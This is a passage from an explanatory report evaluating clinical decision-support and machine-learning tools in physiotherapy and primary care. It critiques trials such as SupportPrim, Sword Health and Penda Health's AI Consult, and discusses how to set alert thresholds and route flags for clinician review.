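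Reinforcement learning can suggest when to change treatment as well as which treatment to use, but it requires the same assumption at every step and far more data. Liew and colleagues say that rehabilitation doesn't yet have the large, varied datasets this would take. The recommendations also hold only for the chosen reward. If the reward is a pain score at twelve weeks and the woman mostly wants to lift her grandchild, the policy that most improves the score may not be the best one for her.

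## Do recommendations change treatment, and do patients do better?

A recommendation can help the woman with back pain only if her physiotherapist treats her differently because of it and the different treatment works better. Physiotherapy has little evidence on either point. Most of it comes from a randomised trial of SupportPrim and a much larger non-randomised study by the company Sword Health. Trials in general practice help to interpret these two studies, though some of them tested systems based on written guidelines.

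### The SupportPrim trial

Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues (2024), in *Personalised decision support in the management of patients with musculoskeletal pain*, randomised 44 Norwegian physiotherapists to provide usual care with or without SupportPrim. They randomised therapists rather than patients, so no therapist had to use the system for one patient and then disregard it for the next. Management was at the therapist's discretion, according to the trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Optimizing management of musculoskeletal pain disorders in primary physiotherapy care* (2021).

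The 724 patients, 358 in the SupportPrim group and 366 in the usual-care group, had pain in the neck, shoulder, back, hip or knee, or more complex pain. The system's collection of 105 past patients didn't grow during the trial. The trial report describes all 105 as successes, but earlier descriptions suggest that the successes were only part of the collection.

The trial had two primary outcomes, both measured at 12 weeks. For overall improvement, patients rated their change on a seven-point scale, and only the best two answers counted. For function, they scored how well they could do an activity that mattered to them, from 0 to 10. A gain counted as clinically important if it was at least 30 per cent of the gap between the starting score and 10. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology's statistical analysis plan, *Optimizing management of musculoskeletal pain disorders in primary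 physiotherapy care (SupportPrim)* (2022), gives the example of a patient who goes from 3 to 5. This patient gains 2 of a possible 7 points, or 28.6 per cent, which is too little to count.

| Outcome at 12 weeks | SupportPrim | Usual care | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall improvement | 165 of 298 (55.4%) | 176 of 321 (54.8%) | 1.18 (0.50 to 2.78) |
| Important gain in function | 173 of 290 (59.7%) | 218 of 310 (70.3%) | 0.41 (0.20 to 0.85) |

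An odds ratio above 1 favours SupportPrim. Overall improvement was practically the same in both groups. On function, patients whose therapists used SupportPrim did almost 11 percentage points worse, a statistically significant difference.

The odds ratio of 0.41 makes that gap look larger than it is. In the raw counts, 173 SupportPrim patients had an important gain and 117 didn't, which gives odds of 1.48, compared with 2.37 for usual care, a ratio of 0.62. The published figure comes from a model that adjusts for the starting score and other features and uses several measurements from each patient, and such models tend to give odds ratios further from 1.

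Granviken and colleagues point out that the difference in function was smaller than the 15 points they had specified in advance. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in NTNU's plan 15 points is the benefit the researchers wanted the trial to be able to detect (a rise in the share of improved patients from 55 to 70 per cent), not a limit on acceptable harm.

The true difference could also be larger than 15 points. Patients of the same therapist tend to have similar results, so 14 patients of one therapist provide less information than 14 patients of 14 therapists. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.05 between patients of the same therapist. The standard correction is then

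design effect = 1 + (14 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.65

which makes the 600 patients with function scores worth about 364 independent ones. A rough confidence interval from the raw counts, widened to allow for this, runs from about 1 to 20 points in favour of usual care. For overall improvement, the same calculation gives a range from roughly 10 points worse to 10 points better with SupportPrim, so the hoped-for gain of 15 points looks unlikely. The result for function may still be a chance finding, since a trial with two primary outcomes has two opportunities for a false alarm.

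Flaws in the trial might have hidden a benefit. The trial scored 5 out of 10 on PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials. It lost marks for incomplete follow-up, how patients entered the trial, and lack of blinding.

Function scores were missing for 68 SupportPrim patients (19 per cent) and 56 usual-care patients (15 per cent), fewer than the 20 to 25 per cent the researchers had expected to lose. Even if all 68 missing SupportPrim patients had improved, the group's rate would have been 67.3 per cent, still below the 70.3 per cent recorded with usual care. The result would reverse only if it were also true that no more than about half of the missing usual-care patients had improved, which is possible but rather far-fetched.

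The lack of blinding is also an unlikely explanation. Therapists knew whether they had the system, and patients scored their own outcomes. This usually makes a new treatment look better, because people expect it to help. The statisticians did not know which group was which.

Recruitment is a bigger worry, because therapists already knew which group they were in when they asked patients to take part, and they made the final decision about who qualified at the first visit. If therapists with SupportPrim tended to enrol harder cases, perhaps hoping for help with them, their patients would have done worse on any treatment. The analysis adjusts for age, sex, education, how long the pain had lasted and starting function, but therapists can notice other differences between patients that it doesn't adjust for.

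### What the therapists did with the advice

The trial's outcomes can't show whether the recommendations changed treatment. Of the twelve secondary outcomes in NTNU's plan, only the number of sessions and the use of painkillers concern what patients received, and neither would reveal a switch from massage to exercise. The researchers also logged how often each therapist clicked in the system, but this measures use of the system rather than changes in treatment.

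Two interview studies partly fill the gap. Before the trial, Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues interviewed four physiotherapists and 12 patients who had tried the system (*Acceptance and use of a clinical decision support system in musculoskeletal pain*, 2023). All four therapists had first looked through the similar cases on their own. Two then went through everything with their patients, one showed the cases to some patients after deciding on the treatment, and one barely involved patients in this part. Most described the recommendations as support for their current practice. One said the treatment on the screen was "quite similar to what I had already started". Another was somewhat unwilling to adopt anything different.

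Klevanger and colleagues heard much the same from ten therapists in the trial itself, in interviews held in spring 2021 and published in June 2026. Each therapist had used the system with 7 to 14 patients, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. A few had taken up some of its suggestions, but most used it to confirm their own plans and were selective about showing patients the treatment screen. Only two of the 11 patients had used that screen with their therapist, and six had seen none of the system's screens.

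The therapists found some value in having their decisions confirmed. One, who worked alone in a remote area, valued knowing that others made the same decisions. Another liked showing patients that "it isn't just me". But a patient who sees the screen only when it supports the therapist will naturally conclude that the computer and the therapist always agree.

The therapists had practical reasons for leaving the screen closed. The screen was hard to explain, and some found its descriptions of past treatment too long or too thin to learn from. Using it also took 10 to 15 minutes in the earlier study, about half of a second visit in Norway. Klevanger and colleagues add that therapists took "decision support" to mean support for their own decisions rather than for decisions shared with the patient. Most patients were happy to leave the choice of treatment to the therapist.

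SupportPrim was also unlikely to surprise the therapists, because its past cases came from ordinary Norwegian physiotherapy and the treatments in them were bound to resemble what the therapists already did. The system matched patients on their outlook for recovery and did not control which kinds of treatment would appear.

The patient profile probably had more influence than the treatment screen. Therapists said it revealed problems with sleep or mental health that they would have missed or that usually took several visits to emerge. One patient who had come about her knee burst into tears when the therapist mentioned her answers on mental health. The therapist then sent a note to her GP, a change in her care that came from the questionnaire and the conversation rather than from a treatment recommendation.

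Overall improvement was about the same in both groups, as one would expect if most therapists gave the treatment they would have given anyway. This doesn't explain the worse result for function, but the interviews contain a few possible reasons. Time spent on screens may have reduced treatment time. One therapist hesitated to show patients a profile in which every arrow was red, because it looked so dismal, and another worried that mapping every problem would lead to overtreatment of people who needed only a few practical tips. Nobody has tested these explanations, and chance or uneven recruitment could explain the difference just as well.

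The recommendations seem to have changed few patients' treatment, so the trial is a poor test of them, though it is a reasonable test of giving physiotherapists this system.

### Twice the caseload at Sword Health

Sword Health, an American company, treats chronic pain remotely. Patients exercise at home in front of a tablet that tracks their movements, and an app provides education and cognitive behavioural therapy. A physiotherapist sets the programme, reviews the session data, exchanges messages with the patient and adjusts the exercises.

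*Applying AI to Safely and Effectively Scale Care to Address Chronic MSK* (Areias, Janela and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the company gave its therapists a learned system and more than doubled their caseload. The system recommends changes to the programme, such as a new exercise or a higher dose, and shows its reasons. The therapist accepts or rejects each recommendation. The system was trained mainly on therapists' earlier decisions, so it is an imitation model of the kind described in the previous section. When it can't make a sufficiently accurate recommendation, it notifies the therapist, who decides without it.

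The study covers 36,186 patients.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12,103 | 24,083 |
| Enrolment | June 2020 to June 2022 | November 2022 to July 2023 |
| Patients per therapist | 57 | 129 |
| Sessions per patient per week | 2.06 | 2.09 |
| Pain reduced by at least 30% | 63% | 64% |
| Completed the programme | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Contacts from the therapist, per patient | 17.3 | 25.1 |
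| Adverse events linked to the programme | 0.69% | 0.58% |

The larger caseload did not appear to harm patients. Satisfaction was slightly higher with the tool, and anxiety fell by about 4 points on a 21-point scale in both groups. Depression scores fell slightly less with the tool (4.0 points, compared with 4.7), though that difference could be due to chance.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. All nine authors list Sword Health as an affiliation, and the company stands to gain if one therapist can look after twice as many patients. The researchers compared patients from different years instead of randomising them. The earlier group enrolled largely during the pandemic, which Areias and colleagues accept may have lowered its completion rate, and the tablet software went from version 1.0 to 2.4 between the two periods. Statistical weighting made the groups more alike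 in age, body mass index and employment, but it can't correct for a change that affected a whole group, such as the software update.

The study also has no comparison group of therapists who treated 129 patients each without the tool. Areias and colleagues understandably considered such a group unethical, but without one we can't tell whether the tool made the larger caseload manageable or the therapists already had time to spare. Caseloads without the tool varied a lot (the standard deviation was 36 patients), so comparing outcomes in busier and quieter months might have provided at least weak evidence.

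Patients reported problems to their therapist, and a therapist with 129 patients might hear about or record fewer of them. The slightly lower rate of adverse events could therefore reflect safer care or worse reporting.

### How much time is left for supervision?

Nothing in the table shows how carefully therapists reviewed the recommendations, but the caseloads do put a ceiling on it. Assume a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes, and suppose a therapist spent all of it reviewing sessions:

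- Without the tool, 57 patients × 2.06 sessions = 117 sessions a week, and 2,400 / 117 is about 20 minutes per session.
- With the tool, 129 patients × 2.09 sessions = 270 sessions a week, and 2,400 / 270 is about 9 minutes per session.

The real figures must be lower, because therapists also take on new patients, hold video calls and take breaks. Over a programme of up to 12 weeks, therapists with the tool contacted each patient about 25 times and received about 15 messages back. If each message took one minute to write or read, messaging would take about seven hours a week for 129 patients, leaving about 7 minutes per session. At the lower caseload, it would take two and a half hours a week and leave 19 minutes per session.

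An average of seven minutes per session may be enough, because the therapist reads a summary rather than watching the session, and many sessions are presumably uneventful. The average also doesn't show how therapists divide their time. Someone who spent two minutes on each of four sessions would have nearly half an hour for the fifth, which would be sensible if the fifth was the one that needed attention.

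The equal outcomes don't really show that therapists reviewed the recommendations. We would expect equal outcomes if therapists had checked every recommendation properly, but outcomes might have been just as good if they had approved nearly everything unread, because the tool had learned to copy therapists' decisions. It is also possible that small adjustments to home exercises make little difference to pain over 12 weeks, in which case neither the tool nor the review mattered much. Many people join a pain programme when their pain is unusually bad and would improve somewhat anyway, and the study had no untreated group to measure that improvement.

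Careful review matters most for a small number of patients, who barely affect average outcomes. Suppose one patient in a thousand had a serious disease causing the pain, and hurried therapists missed every case. Among 24,083 patients, that would be 24 people, and the share with less pain would still round to 64 per cent.

It would be more useful to know how often therapists overrode the tool, and whether they did so in the right cases. Areias and colleagues describe routine checks of the tool against therapists' own decisions, but they don't report how often therapists overrode its recommendations in everyday use. They leave measuring time savings to future research.

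### Trials in general practice and pain rehabilitation

Clinicians may also not use a system at all. Hill, Birkinshaw and colleagues tested a system called Orthopathway in 19 general practices in the English West Midlands (*Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, 2026). Clinicians built its pathways on national guidelines, so it is not a learned system. In the practices that had it, GPs and first contact practitioners, who are usually physiotherapists, used it for 365 of the 4,268 patients with muscle or joint problems seen during the trial, or 8.6 per cent. GPs said that a tool for one type of complaint did not fit well into short consultations with patients who had several.

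The results look impressive for patients whose clinicians did use Orthopathway. Blinded reviewers searched patient records for 12 kinds of poor care, such as a scan for ordinary back pain with no warning signs. They found poor care in 2 of 60 records from these patients, and in 15 of 60 from the control practices. Most of the difference came from two of the 12 kinds: unnecessary back scans, and repeated visits that led only to a prescription. Orthopathway's patients did no better on prescribing and injections.

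However, the researchers counted poor care differently in the two groups. They counted it at any consultation in the control records, but in the other group only at consultations where the clinician had opened Orthopathway, which excluded 37 of 105. When Hill and colleagues counted every consultation, the number of records with poor care in that group rose from 2 to 8, and the difference from the control group was only borderline.

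Even the fairer count doesn't compare randomised groups, because those 60 records came from patients for whom a clinician had chosen to open the system. Clinicians may have opened it for simpler cases, which is another form of confounding by indication. Hill and colleagues point out that when clinicians in the same practices didn't open it, poor care was about as common (16 per cent of consultations) as in the control practices (15 per cent). This is mildly encouraging, but clinicians had also chosen when not to open the system.

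Comparing all patients in both groups of practices keeps the benefit of randomisation, and in that comparison only one decision differed clearly. Clinicians recorded advice on exercise or self-management for 28.5 per cent of patients in the Orthopathway practices and 17.0 per cent in the others. Use of the system can't explain the whole difference, because the Orthopathway figure is still about 23 per cent after subtracting the 365 patients for whom clinicians opened the system. Either the training had a wider effect or the practices differed from the start.

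The trial can't show whether patients felt better. The researchers had planned to ask them, but the computer prompt for doing so didn't work properly, and they changed the primary outcome to quality of care.

The SupportPrim team also ran a trial in Norwegian general practice, following the protocol in *SupportPrim* (Lervik, Vasseljen and colleagues, 2023). This version of the system sorts patients into five groups by 11 features that affect recovery, then shows the treatments matched to each patient's group. The researchers chose those treatments, so the advice is not learned, even if data were used to define the groups. The trial's ISRCTN registration, *Personalized treatment for patients with musculoskeletal disorders in general practice* (2022), lists 299 patients out of a planned 748.

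The trial's results have not yet appeared in a journal. The publication list of Fredrik Granviken, a researcher at NTNU, includes only conference presentations of them, the latest in 2024. The best available clue is a remark by Hill and colleagues, who cite the protocol and describe the trial as underpowered, with no effect on clinicians' behaviour or on patients. Jonathan Hill co-authored the protocol, so he is in a good position to know.

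A British trial in 24 general practices, STarT MSK, had a similar result. It tested a tool that sorts patients by their risk of lasting pain and suggests treatment to match. According to *Stratified Care for Musculoskeletal Conditions in Primary Care*, average pain over six months differed between the groups by only 0.16 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.65 to 0.34). The paper also cites studies in which clinicians also delivered a structured treatment programme, and patients improved on at least one measure. Those studies are weaker evidence because they compared one group of patients with a later one, but they suggest that advice may do little unless a different treatment comes with it.

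Decision support in other fields has had similarly modest effects. Hill and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 122 trials with more than 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the intended care by 5.8 percentage points, but the median improvement in clinical outcomes was only 0.3 per cent.

A better test of a learned system in pain rehabilitation is under way in Sweden. *Person-Centred AI Support in Interdisciplinary Rehabilitation for Chronic Pain* (2025) describes a trial with 400 patients at 20 clinics that compares treatment using the system with standard treatment. The system's developers trained it on more than 100,000 patients from a national registry, nearly a thousand times as many as SupportPrim had. It predicts how each patient will respond to treatment, how well they will be able to work, and how much health care they will use.

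The Swedish trial also avoids two weaknesses of the Norwegian one. Patients and their clinical team decide together which aspects of well-being count most in the primary outcome, so a patient who cares more about sleep than pain can give sleep more weight. The researchers will also use system logs, surveys and interviews to study whether clinicians follow the advice. If patients do no better, the researchers should then be able to tell whether the advice was poor or clinicians didn't use it. The Swedish team has yet to publish results. Researchers have already tested another learned system, the Trier Treatment Navigator for psychotherapists, in a randomised trial.

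## Which cases should be flagged for medical review?

A therapist with 129 patients can't study every session closely, so they need some way to find the few patients who require more attention. Flags can help with this, but a case can be unusual for quite different reasons. For the woman with back pain, a system might raise any of four flags:

- A disease flag: she shows signs of a serious disease that physiotherapy won't treat.
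- An unfamiliar-patient flag: she is unlike the patients whose records the system learned from.
- An unusual-plan flag: her physiotherapist's plan differs from what similar patients received.
- A recommendation flag: the system's own suggestion is risky for her, or too uncertain to give.

Only the disease flag normally needs medical review. The patient's physiotherapist can usually deal with the other three, and a doctor who received all four would have trouble finding the urgent ones. Slow progress can also raise a flag, which the next section covers.

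### Signs of serious disease

Most back pain has no dangerous cause, but a small share comes from cancer, a fracture or pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine. The warning signs, which physiotherapists call "red flags", include unexplained weight loss in someone who has had cancer, a fall in someone with brittle bones, and numbness around the groin with new trouble passing urine. A physiotherapist asks about these at the first visit, and software can repeat the check whenever the patient fills in a questionnaire.

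The simplest method is a written rule, such as flagging anyone who reports groin numbness and bladder trouble. A learned system instead estimates the probability of serious disease from all the recorded signs and flags the case when that probability passes a threshold. With either method, most flags will probably be false alarms because serious disease is rare.

Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 patients have a serious disease. The flag has 80 per cent sensitivity, so it catches 8 of the 10 patients who have the disease. It has 90 per cent specificity, so it correctly stays off for 891 of the 990 who don't.

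| | Serious disease | No serious disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No flag | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 flags, about 7 per cent, are correct. If the woman is flagged, she is still very likely to be free of serious disease, but her risk has risen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13, which is ample reason for her physiotherapist to examine her again.

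The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 1 patient in 1,000 were seriously ill, fewer than 1 per cent of the same system's flags would be correct. A developer who tests a flag in a hospital spine clinic, where serious disease is more common, will therefore find a higher share correct than an ordinary physiotherapy practice would.

### Where to set the threshold

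A lower threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. The table shows four possible thresholds for the same 1,000 patients, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 98% | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 80% | 90% | 107 | 8 | 2 |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 207 | 9 | 1 |
| Very low | 100% | 50% | 505 | 10 | 0 |

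Each additional ill patient takes more flags to find than the one before. Increasing the number of flags from 25 to 107 finds three more ill patients, at about 27 flags each. Finding the next patient takes another 100 flags, and finding the last takes 298.

Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless review. Let p be a patient's probability of serious disease, B the benefit of catching it early, and C the cost of reviewing someone who turns out to be fine. A flag is worth raising when

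p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If catching a case does 99 times as much good as a needless review does harm, the threshold for flagging is 1 per cent. A low threshold makes sense for nerve compression, which can leave someone permanently incontinent, but makes little sense for an exercise that might cause a sore knee.

This calculation assumes that clinicians examine the two-hundredth flag as carefully as the first. In practice they start to ignore alerts when too many are false or trivial, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) cites studies in which clinicians dismissed between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. Some of those dismissals were surely correct, but a clinician who dismisses most alerts may well dismiss an important one out of habit.

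Alert fatigue can cancel out the benefit of a lower threshold. The low threshold in the table produces 207 flags, 9 of them for ill patients. If clinicians properly follow up only 80 per cent of those flags, they will find about 7 of the 9. With the high threshold, they would find 8 by properly following up all 107 flags. They find more ill patients with the low threshold only if they properly follow up more than 8 in 9 of its flags, or about 89 per cent.

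The workload can also be larger than it first seems. Each Sword Health therapist had about 270 sessions a week to review. If a system checked every session and flagged 10.7 per cent of them, as in the first example, each therapist would get about 29 flags a week. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take nearly five hours.

### Patients unlike the training data

A recommendation is less trustworthy for a patient who has few similar patients in the system's records. Measuring the patient's distance from the nearest past cases can detect this. SupportPrim already calculates a similarity, S, between 0 and 1, so the distance to a past case is 1 − S. If the woman's three closest matches have similarities of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88, her average distance is about 0.10. A man of 91 whose three closest matches have similarities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 has an average distance of 0.45.

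A developer can set a threshold by making the same calculation for every past patient, comparing each with all the others, and taking the value that only 5 per cent exceed. If that value were 0.25, the system would flag the man and not the woman. The system would flag about 5 per cent of new patients if they resembled the past ones, so a sudden rise to 15 per cent would suggest that the clinic's patients had changed.

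This flag can only detect differences in the features the system records. Suppose the woman has a rare disorder that makes her joints unstable, and the system doesn't record it. She will look like an ordinary patient with back pain, and no flag will appear. For the same reason, an unfamiliar-patient flag can't replace a disease flag. Someone whose pain comes from cancer may give the same answers about pain, sleep and work as hundreds of other patients, while a healthy 91-year-old may be very different from every past case.

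There is little direct evidence on how well such flags work in physiotherapy, although the problem they address is real. *Machine Learning in Adapted Physical Activity* (Greco, Petrelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed machine learning in exercise for people with chronic conditions and found that testing on outside populations remains uneven. In a small example from Kenya, a language model treated a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) counted this as an error because that level is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It would be hard to flag such cases by calculating their distance from the training data, because a clinic that uses a commercial language model doesn't have that data.

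### Plans unlike what similar patients received

A system can also check the clinician's decision. Hauskrecht and colleagues noted that standard methods for finding outliers look for rare combinations of data, such as the symptoms of a rare disease. They wanted to find decisions that were unusual given the patient's condition. For each drug and laboratory test, they used past records to estimate the probability that clinicians would order it for a patient in a given condition. If x is the condition and y is what the clinician did, the anomaly score is

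A(x, y) = 1 − P(y | x)

If physiotherapists had prescribed rest to 3 of the last 100 patients like the woman, a plan of rest would score 0.97. The researchers calculated each score twice, once with the patient's condition before the decision and once with their condition a day later, and kept the lower one. A decision that seemed odd at first but made sense the next day therefore raised no alert.

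Their models dealt only with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to give heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A physiotherapist might have 20 reasonable exercise programmes to choose from. If each had a probability of 5 per cent, every one would score 0.95 and look like a mistake. A version for physiotherapy would have to group similar programmes, or compare the chosen programme with the most common one.

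Hauskrecht and colleagues built the models from the records of 2,878 heart surgery patients and tested them on 1,608 later patients. Fifteen doctors then reviewed 222 alerts, three doctors to each, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought it was. By that standard, 121 alerts (55 per cent) were useful. The share was 66 per cent for alerts about missing laboratory tests, 49 per cent for drugs that perhaps should have been stopped, and 40 per cent for missing drugs. It rose from 25 per cent among the alerts with the lowest scores to 66 per cent among those with the highest.

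These figures are good compared with the drug-safety alerts that clinicians mostly dismissed, but a hospital shouldn't expect to match them. The researchers chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates, favouring high scores. The doctors also read old records at their own pace, and any two of them agreed only 59 to 80 per cent of the time on whether an alert was useful. An earlier paper from the group, *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems*, applied the idea to a life-threatening reaction to heparin and did better than the existing screening method.

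The obvious objection is that unusual care may be right for an unusual patient. In two of the false alerts, the clinicians were right for reasons that any colleague would have understood at once. In one, the system recommended continuing heparin for a patient whom surgeons were taking back to the operating theatre because of bleeding. The bleeding was recorded in the written progress notes, which the system didn't read. In the other, the system recommended stopping the blood thinner warfarin because a blood test result was high, but the level was acceptable because the patient had a mechanical heart valve.

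The objection also applies to whole professions. When doctors used to prescribe bed rest for back pain, a system that flagged unusual plans would have flagged the clinicians who told their patients to keep moving and missed those who prescribed bed rest. A common treatment has a high probability, and so a low anomaly score, even when it is bad.

Still, departures from usual practice seem worth a second look. In the Minnesota records of surgery to improve walking, operations that departed from usual practice tended to have worse outcomes. Surgeons may have departed from it mostly in their hardest cases, but those cases deserved discussion anyway.

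A reasonable compromise is to treat this flag as a request for a reason. The physiotherapist writes "patient has a mechanical valve" or "tried exercise twice, got worse" and carries on. The system shouldn't block the plan, and managers shouldn't count flags as errors, since that would push clinicians towards average care. It also makes sense to turn this flag off when the unfamiliar-patient flag is on, because the probability P(y | x) comes from similar patients, and a low value means little when there are hardly any.

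### Recommendations that are risky or uncertain

The best physiotherapy evidence on risky recommendations comes from *Identifying the risk of exercises, recommended by an artificial intelligence* (Griefahn, Zalpour and Luedtke, 2024). It studied an app from medicalmotion, a German company listed among the paper's affiliations. The app follows rules written by experts, so it isn't a learned system, but the safety question is the same. Twenty physiotherapists reviewed 944 exercises that the app had recommended to 80 patients and marked whether each one was risky for that patient, meaning that it might increase pain or discomfort.

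The paper's headline result is that 99.92 per cent of the exercises were free of risk. This figure seems to come from counting only the 14 exercises that three physiotherapists agreed were risky, then dividing by all 18,880 ratings (944 exercises × 20 physiotherapists). Those 14 are 1.5 per cent of the exercises. At least 247 exercises, or 26 per cent, seemed risky to one or more physiotherapists.

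Nobody knows which of these figures is closest to the truth, because the physiotherapists hardly agreed on which exercises were risky. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.017. Griefahn and colleagues point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is very common, and another measure gave 0.634. But that figure mostly reflects agreement that ordinary exercises are fine, and flags are meant to pick out the others. On average, a physiotherapist saw a risk for 7.6 of the 80 patients, but one saw a risk for 34. Those with five to ten years' experience saw a risk about two and a half times as often as those with more.

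The physiotherapists' concerns had some basis. Patients rated each exercise after doing it, and they found stretches and other "release" exercises more uncomfortable if a physiotherapist had marked them as risky (4.65 compared with 5.56, on a scale where 0 is painful). Mobility exercises showed no such difference. After the study, the developers added three rules to the app and adjusted several others, which is a good use of recurring flags.

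The physiotherapists in the study judged whether an exercise might hurt, using information that patients had typed into an app. They did not examine any patients, and the study does not cover flagging cases for possible disease. A gentle stretch could therefore be judged safe for someone whose back pain came from a tumour.

A recommendation can also be too uncertain to give, in which case Sword Health's tool leaves the decision to the therapist. One way to detect uncertainty is to train several models on the same task and see whether they agree. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, use five models that each estimate the value of every possible treatment. For each treatment, they divide the standard deviation of the five estimates, σ, by the average, μ. They take the largest result and put it on a scale from 0 to 1:

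u = tanh(max σ / |μ|)

The system flags a case for expert review when u is above 0.2. Suppose the models estimate the value of three exercise sessions a week for the woman at 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62. The standard deviation is 1.6 and the average is 60, so u is about 0.03 and the case is not flagged. If the estimates were 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, the average would be the same but u would be about 0.38, so the system would refer the case to the physiotherapist. (Both examples assume that the models' estimates agree for every other treatment.) Separate written rules block treatments that are unsafe given the patient's vital signs or other drugs.

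Qin and colleagues tested this only on simulated patients. The method can also miss errors, because five models that learned from the same records will have the same gaps. Confounding by indication could lead all five to the same wrong recommendation.

### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

The largest studies of flags in everyday care come from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and usually work without a doctor present. Their software, AI Consult, sends the notes of each visit to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o), which checks the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment for problems. It can raise disease flags and flag problems in the clinician's plan, but it compares the plan with guidelines and general medical knowledge, not with what similar patients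 received.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda divided the alerts into three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can keep their original decision.

Much of Penda's work went into deciding when the check should run and what should trigger an alert. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The check now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes, and takes under three seconds on average. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Missing details in the patient's history did too at first, but this produced so many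 alerts that Penda relaxed the rule.

Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the tool, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

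The alerts did little until Penda persuaded clinicians to act on them. In the first weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors judged written notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care.

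In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

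The trial didn't show a benefit for patients, but it didn't rule out a modest one. The researchers had planned, rather optimistically, for failures to fall by half. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Unlike the earlier study, the trial had no extra incentives to follow the alerts.

An expert panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

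Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credited AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," the officer said. A disease flag should help catch cases like this, but one success doesn't show how many false alarms or missed cases there were.

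Advice that comes with a flag can also be harmful. In the safety review mentioned earlier, doctors examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked an older version of AI Consult for advice. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8 per cent), and in 67 of those it appeared in the clinician's final notes. By contrast, clinicians used the tool's advice to reduce a risk in only 118 of the 547 visits where their first notes contained one. This comparison probably makes the tool look worse than it is, because some of the harmful advice agreed with what the clinician had already written, and follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

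### Who should answer a flag, and how soon?

Penda's clinicians received every alert themselves, which suits a clinic where one person makes all the decisions. In physiotherapy, the right recipient depends on the flag. The table suggests who should receive each type.

| Flag | Who should receive it | What it should contain | When they should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | The physiotherapist, who refers the patient to a doctor if the concern remains | The warning signs, when they began, and what nobody has checked yet | The same day, or immediately for possible nerve compression |
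| Unfamiliar patient | The physiotherapist | How close the nearest past patients are, and which features differ | Before using the recommendation |
| Unusual plan | Whoever made the plan, then a senior colleague if doubt remains | The usual alternatives, how common each one is, and space for a reason | Before treatment starts, or at the next visit if it has started |
| Recommendation | The physiotherapist, with a copy to the developers | The specific risk, or how far the estimates differ | Before the patient sees the recommendation |

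In an emergency, the app should tell the patient to go to hospital at once, because a clinician may not see the flag in time. If the woman reports groin numbness and bladder trouble in a questionnaire on Friday evening and her physiotherapist reads it on Monday, she may be permanently harmed even though the app flagged her case correctly. Less urgent disease flags need a named person to answer them and a second person who takes over if the first doesn't.

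The recipient also needs to know where to look. For example, *PhaseAware* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores squats in exercise videos and reports which part of the movement (going down, at the bottom or coming up) and which part of the body affected the score most. It finds these by hiding one part of the data at a time and measuring how much the score changes. The system also marks borderline cases for review, and a physiotherapist checking one could watch two seconds of video rather than the whole session.

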